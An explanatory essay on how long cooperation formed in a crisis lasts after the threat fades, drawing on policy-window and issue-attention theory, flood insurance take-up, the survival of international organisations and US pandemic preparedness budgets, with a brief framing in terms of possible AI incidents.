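# How long crisis-driven cooperation lasts once the threat recedes

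## What does it mean for cooperation to outlast a crisis?

Crisis-driven cooperation is joint action that governments or companies take because a disaster or near miss has made a danger hard to ignore. It includes treaties, shared funds, inspection schemes and industry standards, often with commitments that the parties had refused a year or two earlier. Some of these arrangements disappear within a few years, while others last for generations. Funding for pandemic preparedness has tended to rise after an outbreak and fall before the next one. The international agreement to protect the ozone layer, signed in 1987, has become stricter over the decades. New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War, according to Econlib's *Government Growth*.

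The difference matters to anyone who hopes to make lasting arrangements during a crisis. That now includes people in AI policy who expect a serious AI incident to lead governments to accept agreements they have so far declined. A serious AI incident here means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes large harm, and the public can see that it did.

Phillip Lipscy (2020), in *COVID-19 and the Politics of Crisis*, defines a crisis as a threat of serious harm combined with time pressure and uncertainty. In ordinary politics, industries and voters know roughly what they would lose under a policy, and they bargain over who bears the burden. Lipscy argues that a crisis weakens this bargaining, which would explain why a government accepts in a crisis what it refused before. People cannot tell which response to a new situation would serve them best. Leaders have to act before anyone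 has worked this out, often through improvised bodies and emergency orders, and fear for survival outweighs disputes over the burden. If Lipscy is right, the bargaining can resume once the pressure eases, and commitments made during the crisis then have to survive among people who have learned what they lose by them.

### What fades, and how a threat recedes

Four things can fade after a crisis, though not necessarily at the same time. The first is attention, which includes news coverage, speeches in parliament and the share of the public who name the problem as important. The second is money, in budgets and in contributions to common funds. The third is legal rules, such as statutes, treaties and licence conditions. The fourth is participation or compliance, meaning whether the parties stay in the arrangement, attend, report and do as they promised. A treaty can remain in force even if its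 members stop filing reports, and an inspectorate can keep its budget for decades after newspapers stop covering it.

Attention, funding, statutes and compliance last for different lengths of time partly because inertia affects each differently. Attention falls unless something renews it, and an annual appropriation ends unless the legislature renews it. A statute stays in force until someone repeals it, unless it has a sunset clause, which ends a law or programme on a set date if legislators do not renew it. Compliance takes effort every day, and a government can let it slip without announcing anything. For these reasons alone, one would expect attention to go first and statutes last.

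"Once the threat recedes" is ambiguous too. A threat may be eliminated, as smallpox was by vaccination. It may become less likely but remain possible, as floods do after engineers build a dam upstream. Or it may only get less attention, as when a city's residents lose interest in earthquakes some years after the last one, though the fault beneath them is as dangerous as before. Ending a measure makes sense in the first case and may make sense in the second, but it is plainly a failure in the third. Observers at the time can find it hard to tell the cases apart, especially when the measure itself keeps the danger low, because its success removes the evidence that it is needed.

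### How a crisis opens the way

The standard account of why commitments arrive in bursts comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals developed by specialists inside and outside government. The politics stream contains the government's partisan make-up, interest groups' positions and politicians' reading of the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, making a large policy change possible. In Kingdon's account, "policy entrepreneurs" still have to connect the three, by investing time and resources in a favoured solution and persuading officials that it answers the problem of the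 moment. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) includes both visible lobbyists and advocates and "hidden" analysts and academics among these entrepreneurs.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that a solution usually has to exist before a problem gets attention, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch. They add that many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. According to the Commons Library's summary of Kingdon, a window closes when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, key people change jobs, or no single alternative wins out. A new law can close the window by giving the impression that the work is done.

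Some policy windows may stay open for a long time. In *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, Nikolaos Zahariadis relaxes Kingdon's assumption that windows are brief and examines US national security policy as a case in which the window is always open.

Kingdon's framework has two weaknesses for studying whether cooperation outlasts a crisis. First, researchers have used it loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, of which only 334 set out to apply it. They also repeat an earlier complaint that its users share a vocabulary but not definitions. Second, Kingdon built the framework to explain how issues reach the agenda, and scholars only later extended it to how policies are carried out and ended. We can infer little from the closing of a policy window about what happens to the policies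 adopted while it was open.

Problems often move up the political agenda because of a focusing event, which is sudden, harmful and widely noticed. Kingdon coined the term but left it vague, and Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, defined it more precisely in 1997. His definition requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare, and to do harm or reveal the possibility of harm. The harm must fall on an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at practically the same time. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much an event will move the agenda.

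*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that many disasters never produce the mobilisation that changes an agenda, and that windows for policy change tend to depend more on accumulated experience than on single events. School shootings in the United States capture attention but seldom change the law, because rival camps fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The paper argues that COVID-19 does not fit the classic definition of a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts and was not confined to one place. The pandemic still dominated Congress and the press, but in early 2021 the paper found that it had not yet led to robust learning for similar hazards.

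### Decay and the ratchet

The case for expecting decay goes back to Anthony Downs, who described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. In Downs (1972), *Up and Down with Ecology*, the cycle has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only specialists and a few interest groups are alarmed.
2. Some dramatic series of events then brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", a mixture of fear and confidence that the country can quickly solve the problem.
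3. The public gradually realises what solving it would cost, including sacrifices by large groups who benefit from the present arrangement. Traffic and smog come from cars that millions of people want to drive.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others are bored, while a newer issue enters its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue attracts less attention, with occasional revivals.

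In Downs's account, people withdraw their attention mainly because they realise, in the third stage, how much a solution would demand. Downs limited the cycle to certain problems, which tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lack anything intrinsically exciting. The cycle would not apply to a danger that touched most people directly, or to one whose remedy demanded little of anyone.

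The opposite expectation is the ratchet effect, the tendency of powers and budgets raised in a crisis to stay above their earlier level afterwards. The economic historian Robert Higgs described it in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which traced the growth of American government through the two world wars and the Great Depression. He found a recurring pattern in which government grows at its normal rate, expands abruptly when a crisis comes, levels off, shrinks partway back when the crisis ends, and then resumes normal growth from a higher base. Higgs counted the shrinking as incomplete only if government after the crisis was larger than it would have been had the earlier trend continued.

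A common explanation for what remains after a crisis is that agencies resist abolition, as do the clients who depend on them. Higgs thought this partly true but too narrow, since it does not account for changes in court doctrine or in the statutes that bind private business. Higgs added that beliefs change too. People who have lived under emergency controls find that some of the predicted horrors did not happen, officials get better at running the controls, and some citizens make careers within them. Eventually, many tolerate what they first accepted as a temporary evil. Higgs also distinguished the resources a government uses from the scope of its authority over economic decisions. Under this distinction, a government can keep expanded powers even where its spending falls a long way.

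Tyler Cowen, quoted with approval by Econlib (2014), objects that most of this growth would probably have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western countries were also moving toward larger government before 1914. This objection weakens the claim that crises explain the size of the modern state more than the claim that particular crisis measures persist. Higgs never said that crises explain all of the state's growth. But Cowen's point does mean that a higher budget ten years after a disaster is weak evidence of the disaster's effect without an estimate of what the budget would have been otherwise.

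Downs and Higgs disagree less than they appear to, because they were describing different things. Downs's curve tracks public attention. He wrote that the institutions, programmes and policies governments create during the burst of interest "almost always persist", and that problems which have been through the cycle keep a higher average level of attention and effort than those not yet discovered. Higgs's ratchet includes a large retrenchment.

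For *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, recording whether each one created, ended or replaced an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, which fell during the peak of public concern or just after it. Activity then fell, but usually stayed above its earlier level. Defence, for example, had 13 changes in 1933–39, 250 in the 1940s, 81 in the 1950s, 29 in the 1960s and 38 from 1970 to mid-1982. Across five policy areas, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it.

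That average deserves some caution. Education is one of the five, although the study's own figures show its activity peaking in the 1970s, when the data end. Housing is not one of them; its activity peaked in the 1940s and then only returned to about its earlier rate. The counts also do not separate the effect of a peak from a general upward trend, which is the problem Cowen raised. They are still consistent with a surge that passes but leaves some of what it built in place.

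### Measuring decay

To compare how fast different things fade, one needs a common measure, and the usual choice is the half-life, the time in which a quantity such as attention or funding falls by half. It suits exponential decay, in which the quantity loses the same proportion in every equal period. If a quantity falls from a starting value to an end value over a time *t*, then

half-life = ln 2 × *t* / ln(start/end)

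where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an invented case. A government spends 200 million a year on flood defence before a flood, 900 million in the year of the flood, and 300 million four years after that. The ratio of start to end is 3, so the half-life is 0.693 × 4 / 1.099, or about 2.5 years.

The answer depends on what one counts. Of the 900 million, 200 million predated the flood, so the surge fell from 700 million to 100 million, with a half-life of only 1.4 years. If spending then settles at 300 million, the budget is still 50 per cent larger than before, which looks like a ratchet. But if spending had been growing by 10 per cent a year before the flood, it would have reached about 322 million by then anyway, and by Higgs's test there is no ratchet.

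The formula also assumes a smooth fall between two points, so it misdescribes a programme that ran at full strength for four years and then lost two thirds of its budget in one vote. A second disaster can mean that the decline has to be measured from a new starting point. An arrangement that has grown has no half-life. The formula doesn't apply to a single law either, because a law is either in force or not. For laws and memberships, the nearest equivalent is the time by which half of a group of them have ended.

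Each of the four things also needs its own evidence. For attention, DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of disease outbreaks in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* for each quarter from 1995 to 2020. Budgets are easy to find but, as Peters and Hogwood warn, they can rise merely because more people qualify for a benefit, even if no politician has taken an interest. Their own measure is a count of events, but an organisation that carries on unchanged generates none, so a decade without events may mean stability as easily as neglect.

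An organisation's formal end date can mislead, because its work may continue after it closes or stall while it still exists. Peters and Hogwood distinguish termination, in which government abolishes an organisation and puts nothing in its place, from succession, in which a new body takes over similar problems or the same clients. Succession is common. In commerce, it made up 76 per cent of all changes in the 1940s, after the New Deal had created many new organisations, compared with 38 per cent in the 1930s. Downs offered the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, as an example of persistence in 1972. Congress replaced it with a smaller agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981, but Head Start, the preschool programme it had launched, had already moved to another department and continued after both agencies closed. Conversely, counting every body that formally exists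 as active would include zombie organisations, which are international bodies that make little progress on their purpose.

The choice of cases can distort the answer even more than the choice of metric. People mostly remember the crisis agreements that lasted, so a study of these alone will suffer from survivor bias and find that crisis agreements last. It will miss measures that lapsed so quietly that nobody wrote their history, and disasters that produced no measure at all. Researchers can avoid the second omission by using Birkland's definition, which includes the word "potential", to list events before knowing which of them changed anything. They can avoid the first by listing every measure that governments adopted after a given crisis and following all of them forward, much as Peters and Hogwood took every organisational change they could find in the official government manual instead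 of choosing well-known agencies. Recent measures need separate handling, because if a measure is two years old and still in force, we know only that it can last two years.

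## How quickly do attention, precautions and institutions fade on average?

Some of the best data on fading attention concern songs, films and scientific papers, because each play, viewing or citation leaves a record. Attention to all three falls quickly at first and then much more slowly.

A mathematical model explains this shape with two kinds of memory. Communicative memory is what people keep alive by talking about something. Cultural memory consists of recordings, articles and other records that people can return to after the talk has stopped. In the model, a new song starts with an amount N of communicative memory and no cultural memory. Communicative memory disappears at a rate p and turns into cultural memory at a rate r, while cultural memory declines at a rate q. Total attention after t years, S(t), is the sum of the two:

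S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q) e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

The first exponential shrinks quickly and produces the early fall, while the second shrinks slowly and produces the long tail. If p is 0.75, r is 0.10 and q is 0.05 a year, attention halves within about a year. At that pace, less than 0.1 per cent would remain after ten years. Under the model, about 7.6 per cent remains, and attention then takes about 14 years to halve again. A half-life calculated from the first months after an event can therefore greatly underestimate how much attention remains over the following decade.

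The two-part curve fits the data better than a single exponential across about 485,000 physics papers, 1.7 million US patents, and thousands of songs, films and athletes' biographies. Popular items attract attention partly because they are already popular, so the analysis compares items of similar success. The early phase is defined as ending when the decline has slowed to twice the rate of the tail. It lasts about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for the biographies.

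These are cultural products, not policies, so the 5.6 years does not estimate how long a government will care about a disaster. The figures for songs, films and biographies also come from comparing old and new items at one moment, rather than following the same items as they aged. The shape of the curve may apply to disasters better than the durations do. It would fit the last stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle if inquiry reports and anniversaries sustain attention to a disaster roughly as recordings sustain attention to a song.

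### Flood insurance

Flood insurance in the United States is an example of a precaution that people have to pay for every year. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners who want cover buy a separate policy through the National Flood Insurance Program, which the federal government created in 1968. The programme sets prices by flood zone and does not charge a household more because its home has flooded, so a rise in purchases after a flood is unlikely to be due to a change in price.

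Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied communities hit by floods that led the president to declare a disaster between 1990 and 2007. He compared the number of flood insurance policies per person in each community with the number in the year before the flood, adjusting for statewide changes in each year. The number showed no trend before a flood. It rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above the pre-flood level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When a second flood hit the same community, the rise and decline repeated.

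The rise was small, so a town with 100 policies would have had 109 at the peak. The effect was shrinking all along, so its half-life must be shorter than nine years. How long a shrinking effect stays distinguishable from zero also depends on how much data the researcher has, so such estimates from different samples are only roughly comparable.

One more flood tells homeowners little about their risk that they couldn't already learn, because most communities have decades of flood records and maps that show where each property lies in relation to the flood plain. It is therefore odd that flood insurance purchases rose after floods. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who gave equal weight to every flood since 1958, the changes in their beliefs did not match the purchases. Simulated homeowners who gave more weight to recent floods matched them better. Real homeowners did not seem to be learning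 about the likely damage either, because purchases rose by about as much after cheap floods as after expensive ones.

Television coverage alone also increased purchases. In communities that did not flood but shared a television market with a flooded area, the increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years.

The effect of a flood may wear off because residents forget it, or because they move away and sell to people who never experienced it. Gallagher's evidence on turnover is mixed. Flood insurance purchases fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers contribute to the decline. But when he compared counties by the share of people moving in, he found no significant difference.

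Other estimates put the return to normal sooner. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* (Kousky, 2017) examined all the states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2010. A hurricane in the previous year raised insurance purchases by 7.2 per cent, and the effect had died out by three years after the storm. Where flood insurance is voluntary, a disaster declaration raises the share of homes with cover by about 7 per cent in the following year, and the effect is gone after five years. The increase is considerably larger if there was also a flood the year before.

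Kousky attributes most of the rise to a federal rule requiring households that accept disaster aid to hold flood insurance. After accounting for these compulsory policies, Kousky found that hurricanes raised voluntary purchases by only 1.5 per cent. The requirement normally lasts three years, so a fall in the third year may reflect its expiry rather than fading memory.

The aid rule cannot explain all of the increase in insurance purchases, though. In Gallagher's study, residents of communities that did not flood had no damage to claim aid for, but they still bought more insurance after seeing a flood on the local news.

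In *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, Petkov and Ortega (2024) compared flood insurance purchases inside New York's official flood zone with purchases just outside it, before and after Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012. The zone covers areas where the annual chance of flooding is at least 1 per cent. The rule applied to people inside the zone but mostly not to those outside. About 30 per cent of buildings within 250 metres of the zone flooded during Sandy, roughly a third of the rate inside. Before the storm, neighbourhoods mostly inside the zone had about 78 policies for every 100 houses, and those just outside had about 26. Purchases rose steeply in both areas after the storm. The increase inside the zone had vanished after three years, but the increase just outside lasted until at least 2021, when the insurance data end, about nine years after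 the storm.

The types of policy people bought help explain the difference. Petkov and Ortega attribute the temporary rise inside the zone to the aid requirement. Residents there may already have known they were at risk, or they may have learned it from Sandy and then found the insurance too expensive to keep. Many people outside the zone had probably assumed they were safe, and some were seeing their homes flood for the first time. They could also buy insurance cheaply. On this reading, a precaution lasts when the event has taught people something new and they can afford to keep acting on it.

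This account is plausible, but it covers only one storm in one city. The data cover neighbourhoods rather than households, so they cannot show whether the same families kept their policies. The programme has since changed how it sets prices, so cheap policies of the kind sold outside the zone are no longer widely available. People might learn as much from a similar storm today, but the resulting increase in policies might not last as long.

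Gallagher suggests multi-year contracts or automatic renewal to keep flood insurance purchases at the level they reach just after a flood. This would probably benefit many homeowners, but the gain is not certain because, he notes, most pay 30 to 40 per cent more than the programme's estimate of their expected losses.

### How often international organisations end

Most international organisations, unlike insurance policies, continue until their members close or abandon them.

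*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2006, each with a written charter, at least three member states and a permanent staff or secretariat. By 2016, 216 of them, or about two fifths, had ceased to exist. Neither this sample nor the other samples of organisations discussed below are limited to bodies born of crises, so they give a base rate for comparison. Crisis-born bodies might do worse than average because governments design them in a hurry, or better because they start with unusual support.

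The two-fifths figure covers organisations of very different ages, from ten years to nearly two hundred. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, but this average excludes the survivors and so understates the typical lifespan.

About 28 per cent of the organisations that ended were replaced by a successor, and another 19 per cent merged with another body or became part of one. So in nearly half of all cases some of the work probably continued elsewhere, much as Peters and Hogwood found inside the American government. About 22 per cent simply fell into disuse. Only four organisations ended because their founding treaties expired, which suggests that governments rarely put expiry dates in such treaties, or usually renew them.

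An organisation's risk of ending drops sharply over its first three decades, falls more slowly until it is about 50 years old, and then levels off. Young organisations are especially at risk in turbulent times. Between 1939 and 1949, 55 per cent of organisations less than ten years old ended, compared with 27 per cent of all organisations. Upheaval also raises the risk for older organisations. About 35 per cent of organisations ended in the decade around the First World War and 18 per cent in the decade after 1989, but only 6 per cent in the quieter decade before 1989.

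Organisations with few members are also more likely to end. In the fairly stable years from 1968 to 1978, those that ended had 8 members on average, compared with 28 for those that survived. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that a large membership may partly reflect success, since states tend to join organisations that already work well. But size may also help in itself, because an organisation with 150 members can survive losing several to war or political change, whereas one with three members cannot survive losing any.

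Over the whole period, security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, which set standards, share scientific data or run services such as the post. In the First World War, 46 per cent of non-technical organisations ended, against 11 per cent of technical ones. In the Second, the figures were 38 and 16 per cent. The International Telecommunication Union, which dates from 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, from 1874, both still operate. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that technical organisations last because countries build their own systems around a shared standard, which makes it expensive to abandon, and because they need to exchange letters and measurements whoever is in power. During the Great Depression, however, technical bodies ended at a slightly higher rate than the others, possibly because they ran out of money.

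On this evidence, joint technical standards for a hazard would be more likely to last than a joint security body set up to deal with it. But technical organisations may last because their tasks give governments little to fight about, and calling a contentious task technical does not make it less contentious. The International Copyright Organization, founded in 1952, handled a subject that seemed uncontentious, but it ended in 1971 amid a dispute between countries that exported books and poorer countries that imported them.

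Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, dispute how much outside shocks explain the death of organisations. In a sample of 150 organisations, they separated those that died outright from those that other bodies replaced or absorbed. Only the size of the secretariat significantly predicted outright death, and organisations with larger staffs were less likely to die. Wars between members, economic crises and changes in domestic politics did not predict it. They conclude that it is misleading to say organisations regularly die, because large ones seldom do.

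The two findings can be partly reconciled, because a world war may raise the risk for every organisation while each one's staff and resources affect whether it survives. But a large staff may itself be a result of strong support, since governments pay for big secretariats in organisations they value. Debre and Dijkstra recognise this problem and do not claim to have settled which causes which. More surprisingly, they found that organisations with more flexible treaties did not survive any better in their sample. Negotiators often work hard on clauses that let members withdraw, amend the treaty or adapt its rules, so that the organisation can absorb shocks.

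### Organisations that exist but do little

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international economic organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. About 52 per cent were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead.

To sort them, she used a yearbook of international organisations and a standard model that predicts how much two countries will trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when the yearbook left it out or listed it as inactive. An active organisation was alive if its members traded at least as much as the model predicted, and a zombie if they traded less.

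This is a rough test. Trade can fall short for reasons outside a secretariat's control, and members may trade a lot because of some other agreement. The test also ignores useful work outside an organisation's original purpose. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade after its founding in 1975, but from 1990 it took on security work and built what many observers regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping arrangements. The 38 per cent figure therefore applies only to this test and this kind of organisation, and does not show that the same share of all international bodies are zombies.

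Gray argues that organisations stay alive when they can recruit good staff and those staff have enough independence to act. An organisation that struggles to recruit can decay for decades without any government deciding that it should. The Caribbean Community, a regional trade body, placed its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the western hemisphere, and its capital became dangerous. A report the Community commissioned in 2012 found that it had trouble filling senior posts and that many of its most committed staff were past retirement age.

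Some organisations recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African states, stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and did not meet in full again until 2012. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, replaces the three categories with four states through which an organisation can move in any order. The test is whether its meetings and its outputs, such as decisions, reports and inspections, are rising, steady or falling compared with its own past:

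- **Life:** meetings and outputs both hold steady or grow.
- **Stagnation:** members keep meeting but outputs fall, or both stay flat at a low level.
- **Change:** outputs grow, often in new forms, while meetings hold steady or decline.
- **Decline or death:** meetings and outputs both fall over a sustained period.

The next step is to ask why an organisation is producing little. More staff might help if its members want action but the secretariat lacks the people to deliver it, though not if the members are unwilling to authorise anything. The framework does not measure whether an organisation achieves its goals, since a busy one can produce documents that change nothing. Some patterns can also be interpreted only in later years. More meetings with no more output, for example, may mean empty routine or the start of a renegotiation.

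An observer who applied Gray's categories to the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1958 would have recorded stagnation, and could easily have recommended closing it. The United States had set it up in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe after the war. By the mid to late 1950s the money was running out and the organisation had lost its main job. Its members tried to negotiate a European free trade area and failed. But they kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned the organisation into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which still collects data and reviews national policies.

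Regional organisations can also grow some years after a crisis, instead of surging during it and then fading. *The Short and Long(er) of It* (2020) followed 30 regional economic organisations over four decades. Immediately after an economic crisis, their structures and range of tasks did not grow, which the study attributes to protectionism, nationalism and political instability. They did grow in later years, as interest groups and the public became more favourable and governments used the organisations to demonstrate their own competence. However, the study measured what the organisations were set up to do, and Gray's zombies show that an organisation can have an impressive structure and still achieve little.

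### When members leave or the enemy disappears

States have announced withdrawals from international organisations more than 400 times since 1913. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014 and found that, on average, a withdrawal did not raise the risk of an organisation's death, although commentators often treat one as the start of a collapse. Several withdrawals in the same year did not raise the risk either. Only about 7 per cent of the 136 deaths, which exclude organisations that another had replaced or absorbed, came after any withdrawal. In 40 per cent of cases, the state that left later rejoined.

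Who leaves seems to matter more. When a founding member announced its exit, an organization's estimated risk of death in the following year was about five times as high, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.4 to 20 times. This may be because other members follow the founders' example. By contrast, organizations were more likely to survive when an economically powerful state withdrew. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a powerful state's exit can prompt reforms that bring it back, or unite the remaining members.

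That last result is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect is so extreme that it probably means no organisation died in the year after a powerful state withdrew. With 100 such withdrawals and only about 0.7 per cent of organisations dying in any given year, one would expect fewer than one death even if withdrawals had no effect. Tests over longer periods gave mostly similar results. It is safer to conclude that organisations usually survive the loss of a powerful member than that the loss helps them.

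If few organisations collapse after a member formally withdraws, participation must usually decline in less visible ways. Gray describes members who stop paying their dues and send fewer and more junior delegates, until the secretariat cannot hire staff or hold worthwhile meetings.

Military alliances are a hard test of whether cooperation outlasts a threat, because an alliance formed against an enemy would seem to have no purpose once the enemy has gone. NATO and its Soviet-led rival, the Warsaw Pact, both lost their original threat when the Cold War ended. The Pact's members dissolved it in 1991, while NATO admitted new members and took on new missions. One explanation, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni takes from the political scientist Celeste Wallander, is that an organisation adapts more easily when it has assets it can use for many purposes. These include ways of sharing information, settling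 disputes and making joint decisions, which don't depend on who the enemy is.

Comparing the two alliances cannot show that such assets made the difference, because the Soviet Union was also falling apart in 1991 and the United States was not. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization is a useful third case because it was also an American-led alliance against communism, but it ended while the United States was still powerful. Its members dissolved it in the 1970s, after the United States and China had improved their relations and it had lost its purpose. Studies of why NATO survived have rarely compared it with alliances like this one, so they may suffer from survivor bias.

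## Why does money for pandemic preparedness rise and fall?

Unlike an international organisation, most preparedness spending ends unless a legislature or donor renews it. Two American programmes show what can happen to such money over 25 years. The federal government set up both after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed.

The Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme (PHEP) pays state, local and territorial health departments to run laboratories, track outbreaks and plan for emergencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) manages it. The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) pays for regional coalitions of hospitals, ambulance services and public agencies that plan for a surge of patients. Another federal health agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), manages HPP.

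### Two budgets since 2001

PHEP's funding peaked at $940 million in 2002 and had fallen to $651 million by 2016, according to HSToday, which took its figures from an advocacy group, the Trust for America's Health. HPP's fell by half, from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million in 2016. These are fiscal years, which begin the previous October. The half-life formula gives the following results:

| Programme | Peak | 2016 | Half-life, ignoring inflation | Half-life after inflation |
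|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEP | $940 million (2002) | $651 million | 26 years | 15 years |
| HPP | $515 million (2004) | $255 million | 12 years | 9 years |

The last column uses the US consumer price index, which rose by about 33 per cent from 2002 to 2016 and by 27 per cent from 2004 to 2016. In 2016 prices, PHEP's peak was worth about $1.25 billion, so the programme had lost nearly half its purchasing power, while HPP had lost about 60 per cent.

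After 2016, PHEP's appropriation rose in dollars but fell in purchasing power. The 2026 appropriation was $735 million, 13 per cent more than in 2016, but prices had risen by about a third by 2025. Measured from 2002 to 2026 instead of to 2016, PHEP's half-life is about 68 years without adjusting for inflation and about 20 years after adjusting. The choice of end year makes a large difference, especially to the unadjusted figure. Inflation also lets legislators shrink a programme without voting to cut it, by approving roughly the same number of dollars each year.

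Even so, PHEP's funding has decayed more slowly than the effect of a flood on insurance, which Gallagher could no longer detect after nine years. PHEP still has more than 40 per cent of its original purchasing power after 24 years. Because the programme was essentially new in 2002, there is little earlier spending to subtract, and most of what remains looks like a ratchet effect. Downs expected the same of programmes created in a burst of public interest. But Cowen's objection applies here too, since Congress might have created something similar after a later outbreak even without the 2001 attacks.

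Some of the early fall may also have been reasonable, because equipping laboratories and writing plans for a new programme may cost more than maintaining them. The totals do not show how much of the decline came from these lower costs. The Trust for America's Health wants Congress to provide $1 billion for PHEP in 2027, which would still be well below the 2002 level, adjusted for inflation.

### What health departments receive

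An appropriation is the amount Congress makes available, and an award is the amount an agency passes on. *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, puts PHEP awards at $654 million in 2024, $81 million less than the $735 million appropriated. HPP awards were $240 million that year.

HPP's budget line is especially easy to misread. Congress provided $307 million for 2026, up from $255 million for 2016, but the two totals may not cover the same activities, so the increase is weak evidence that the original programme grew. According to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*, only $240 million of the 2026 total was for the cooperative agreements that fund the states and their coalitions. The line also included $28.5 million for a network that treats patients with especially dangerous infections, along with several smaller items.

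Money can also arrive late. States expected their 2025 HPP funds in July, but the federal health department did not release most of them until late September, according to KFF Health News' *White House Calls This 9/11-Era Fund ‘Wasteful.’* A health department that cannot rely on a payment date may hesitate to hire, even if the annual total stays the same.

The Trump administration has proposed abolishing HPP two years in a row. In its budget request for 2026, it called the programme "wasteful and unfocused" and argued that states and cities should pay for their own preparedness. Officials in Texas and California told KFF Health News that they depended on the money. Texas received more than $20 million in 2025 and had already settled its state budget through August 2027, so it could not easily have replaced the grant. Part of the money supports a medical task force that responded to the Uvalde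 school shooting in 2022 and to deadly floods in 2025.

Past budget cuts give some reason to doubt that states would make up the difference. HSToday reports that 16 states cut their public health budgets between 2013–14 and 2014–15, and that six had made cuts for at least three years in a row. Median state spending per person was $33.50, almost exactly the same as in 2008 despite seven years of inflation. But these figures cover public health generally, so a state might protect its disaster planning while cutting something else.

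Congress rejected the proposal for 2026. A law signed on 3 February 2026 provided $735 million for PHEP and kept HPP's $307 million, as McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman (2026) report in *Ready or Not*. The administration tried again for 2027, requesting $350 million for PHEP and nothing for HPP. On 9 June the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would raise PHEP's funding slightly, to $750 million, and cut HPP's to $70 million. According to NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026), the committee said that funding constraints had led it to end HPP's formula grants, the part that reaches every state. NACCHO represents local health departments, which have a stake in the outcome.

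None of these amounts is law. Flynn (2026), in *Shutdown Averted, A New Era of Cost Pressures*, reports that in early September President Trump signed a stopgap bill that funds the government until 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own bill only on 16 November, and at the start of December Congress had not settled either programme's budget for 2027. Although both programmes began in response to the same attacks, one may soon lose most of its money while the other gains a little.

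A stable budget is also a poor measure of how well a programme works. The federal health department has defined 15 capabilities for public health systems and four for health care, such as testing large numbers of samples for a new germ. GAO found that the department does not collect or analyse information on whether states and cities have these capabilities. To receive funding, recipients must complete 34 activities for PHEP and 29 for HPP over five years, but completing a required exercise doesn't prove that a laboratory could cope with a pandemic.

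Coordination between the two programmes has weakened too. From 2012 to 2018, CDC and ASPR jointly managed them and wrote their funding rules. The agencies now rely on monthly meetings, which ASPR officials described as informal and without agendas. This change does not show up in the budget tables, and auditors found it by interviewing officials and reading old funding notices.

### Emergency money

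In an emergency, Congress usually passes a supplement, a one-off sum on top of the regular budget. In December 2014 it gave about $5.4 billion for the response to Ebola in West Africa and at home. In February 2016, as the Zika virus spread through the Americas, the Obama administration asked for $1.9 billion, but Congress did not agree on $1.1 billion until late September. In the meantime, the administration paid for the Zika response with money left over from Ebola and about $44 million from Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP), which health departments lost from their regular preparedness funding.

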